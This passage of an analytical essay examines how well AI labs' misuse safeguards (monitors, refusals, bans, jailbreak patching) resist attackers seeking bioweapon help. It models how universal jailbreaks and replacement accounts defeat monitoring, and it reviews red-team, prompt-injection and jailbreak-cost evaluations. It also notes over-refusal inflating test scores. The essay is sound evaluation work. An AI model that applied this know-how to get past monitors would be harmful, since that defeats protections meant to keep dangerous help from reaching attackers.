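| 10 | 71% | 23% |

Ten accounts undo most of the protection at b = 10%, so a lot depends on how well OpenAI can keep banned users out.

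But one useful answer isn't enough to make a weapon. Suppose the attacker needs ten, has one account, and must find a new way past the monitor for each answer. At b = 10%, their chance of getting all ten is P¹⁰, or about one in 2.3 billion.

This number is much too reassuring, for two reasons. If the attacker can replace each banned account and keep the answers they already have, they will eventually get all ten, using about 76 accounts on average. If the first method that works is a universal jailbreak, the other nine answers are easy to get. The table below assumes that such a method gets past the monitor 95% of the time once the attacker has found it.

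| At b = 10% | A new method for each answer | One reusable method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ten answers from a single account | 1 in 2.3 billion | 11% |
| Average number of accounts lost, if the attacker can replace them | 76 | 8 |

An attacker with a universal jailbreak can reuse it for every question, so getting ten answers is barely harder than getting one. The number of steps needed to build a weapon therefore does very little to protect the public from that attacker, though it protects well against someone who has to find a new way past the safeguards at each step.

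The values of b and the 95% are invented, and m comes from a test without adaptive attackers, so these figures are not estimates of real risk. But the gap between the two columns is large enough that it would remain under most reasonable changes to the inputs.

### OpenAI's case for friction

OpenAI doesn't claim that its monitors catch everything. Since it expects an attacker to need repeated help, it counts on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". OpenAI also accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and tries to make them slow and difficult to find.

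The arithmetic supports much of this. A single miss by the monitor does little for someone who needs many answers, and even imperfect bans sharply reduce the chance of success for anyone with one account. Patching jailbreaks also helps. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks and OpenAI finds and fixes each jailbreak after two weeks. The attacker then needs six jailbreaks instead of one, and their chance of finding all six from a single account falls to about one in 400,000. If they can replace their accounts, they would lose an average of about 46 accounts instead of 8.

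Patches don't help against a secret jailbreak that the monitors never flag, which can keep working for the whole 12 weeks.

The strength of OpenAI's argument also depends on who is attacking. Its threat models for Astra cover lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. Friction should work best against a lone novice, who probably has few accounts and learns little from each block. That fits the High threshold, which is about novices. A state programme can pay experts to search for a jailbreak and obtain as many accounts as it needs. An autonomous agent could make thousands of attempts, but it would also trigger many flags.

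OpenAI calls it a hypothesis that novices need repeated, tailored help. If a model could give a novice most of what they need in two or three answers, each answer the monitor missed would matter more. A recall figure measured on earlier models would not reflect this change.

### Counting attempts

A test can get closer to an attacker's real chances by allowing several attempts, as OpenAI does in one of its tests of Astra. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The attackers, which OpenAI derived from its internal red teaming, can question the model, read its answers and change their strategy over several turns. Graders score each answer by whether it could meaningfully help with a harmful request.

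OpenAI plots the pass rate against the number of attempts and reports that Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training, and they were quite different from the ones used in it. The result is therefore better evidence of general robustness than a high score against familiar attacks would be.

The shape of such a curve can also suggest why a model fails. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's fixed set. If attempts were independent, a model with that refusal rate would refuse every attempt about 76% of the time when the attacker had 10 tries, and about 25% of the time with 50. A curve that stayed well above these values would suggest that the failures are concentrated in a few requests and that the model keeps refusing the rest however often the attacker tries. If the curve fell faster, that would suggest the attackers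 were learning.

But OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards, with no monitors to block answers and no bans. The result shows how well Astra's refusals withstand adaptive attackers, but it can't be used to estimate m or b. A model can also score well by refusing too much. OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

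Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on against a different problem, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent will read and obey them. Using 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

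If the attempts were independent, Astra's 8.5% would correspond to a failure rate of about 0.6% per attempt, or an average robustness of 99.4%. That sounds much safer than an 8.5% chance of being compromised. Astra scored 99.79% in OpenAI's own prompt injection test, which averages over single queries. The two tests used different attacks, so the scores don't have to agree, but a reader who saw only the average could easily underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

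The Gray Swan test includes safeguards and repeated attempts but uses a fixed set of attacks, while OpenAI's multi-attempt test has adaptive attackers but no monitors. Running a biology test against adaptive attackers, with monitors and bans switched on, would directly measure how well these safeguards work.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

Since OpenAI aims to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, another sensible measure is how long skilled people need to find one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. They needed ten minutes for the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and more than seven hours and a new method for the later one.

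That is about 40 times as much effort, an improvement that a recall figure might not show. Seven hours is still only one working day for an expert, though the institute expects a novice to need far longer. The institute doesn't name the two systems, so the result can't be attributed to OpenAI's monitors.

The extra effort delayed the attack, but the two jailbreaks performed similarly once the testers had them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in general, the universal jailbreaks it finds reliably extract forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. This resembles the "one reusable method" column above, where almost all the difficulty is in finding the method. The institute adds that complying with a harmful request isn't necessarily dangerous, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

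By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Testing only whether one exists would therefore produce the same result for every product, but the time needed to find one still distinguishes strong defences from weak ones.

The time a jailbreak takes also differs between well-defended and neglected subjects. In one example from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, a jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful categories on the same model took about ten minutes. The gap probably reflects the extra monitors and training that developers add for biology. Even within one category, the institute has found uneven coverage, with some malicious requests getting a direct answer without a jailbreak.

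More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Using data from a public competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a standard science benchmark and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so the score explains less than 10% of the variation in resistance). Astra's greater ability alone is therefore no reason to expect better protection.

In 2026, the institute's experts spent six hours on a jailbreak of GPT-5.5. That time isn't directly comparable to the seven hours for biology, because the GPT-5.5 jailbreak concerned cybersecurity and the systems may also differ.

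Hours also depend heavily on the testers' skill and on how much access they have to the safeguards. A fair comparison between systems needs similar testers working under similar conditions.

OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation by the model under attack. That total shows how hard OpenAI looked, but not how much searching it took to find the first serious jailbreak. The attackers could see Astra's chain of thought and the safeguard policies, so an outsider would probably need to search longer.

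### The price of a jailbreak, and how Anthropic compares

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions and estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with any attack it ran, and found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest and weakest models differed by more than a hundredfold.

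This is the closest available comparison between OpenAI's safeguards and Anthropic's, and it gives both the same lower limit on cost, $14,000. The true cost could still be $15,000 for one model and $1 million for the other. FAR.AI also tested each system as a whole, so the result doesn't measure how much the monitors contributed.

Monitors may matter at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute links the improvement in biological safeguards to several additions, including OpenAI's work on safety training and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it calls a real-time monitoring measure. It also credits companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. The two companies therefore seem to have broadly similar defences, although the institute doesn't separate the effect of each layer.

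A cost of $14,000 would put off many lone attackers, but a well-funded group could easily afford it. It is less than a third of the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak of GPT-5.6, so an honest researcher would have a good reason to spend that much. Anyone who receives a finished jailbreak avoids most of the cost.
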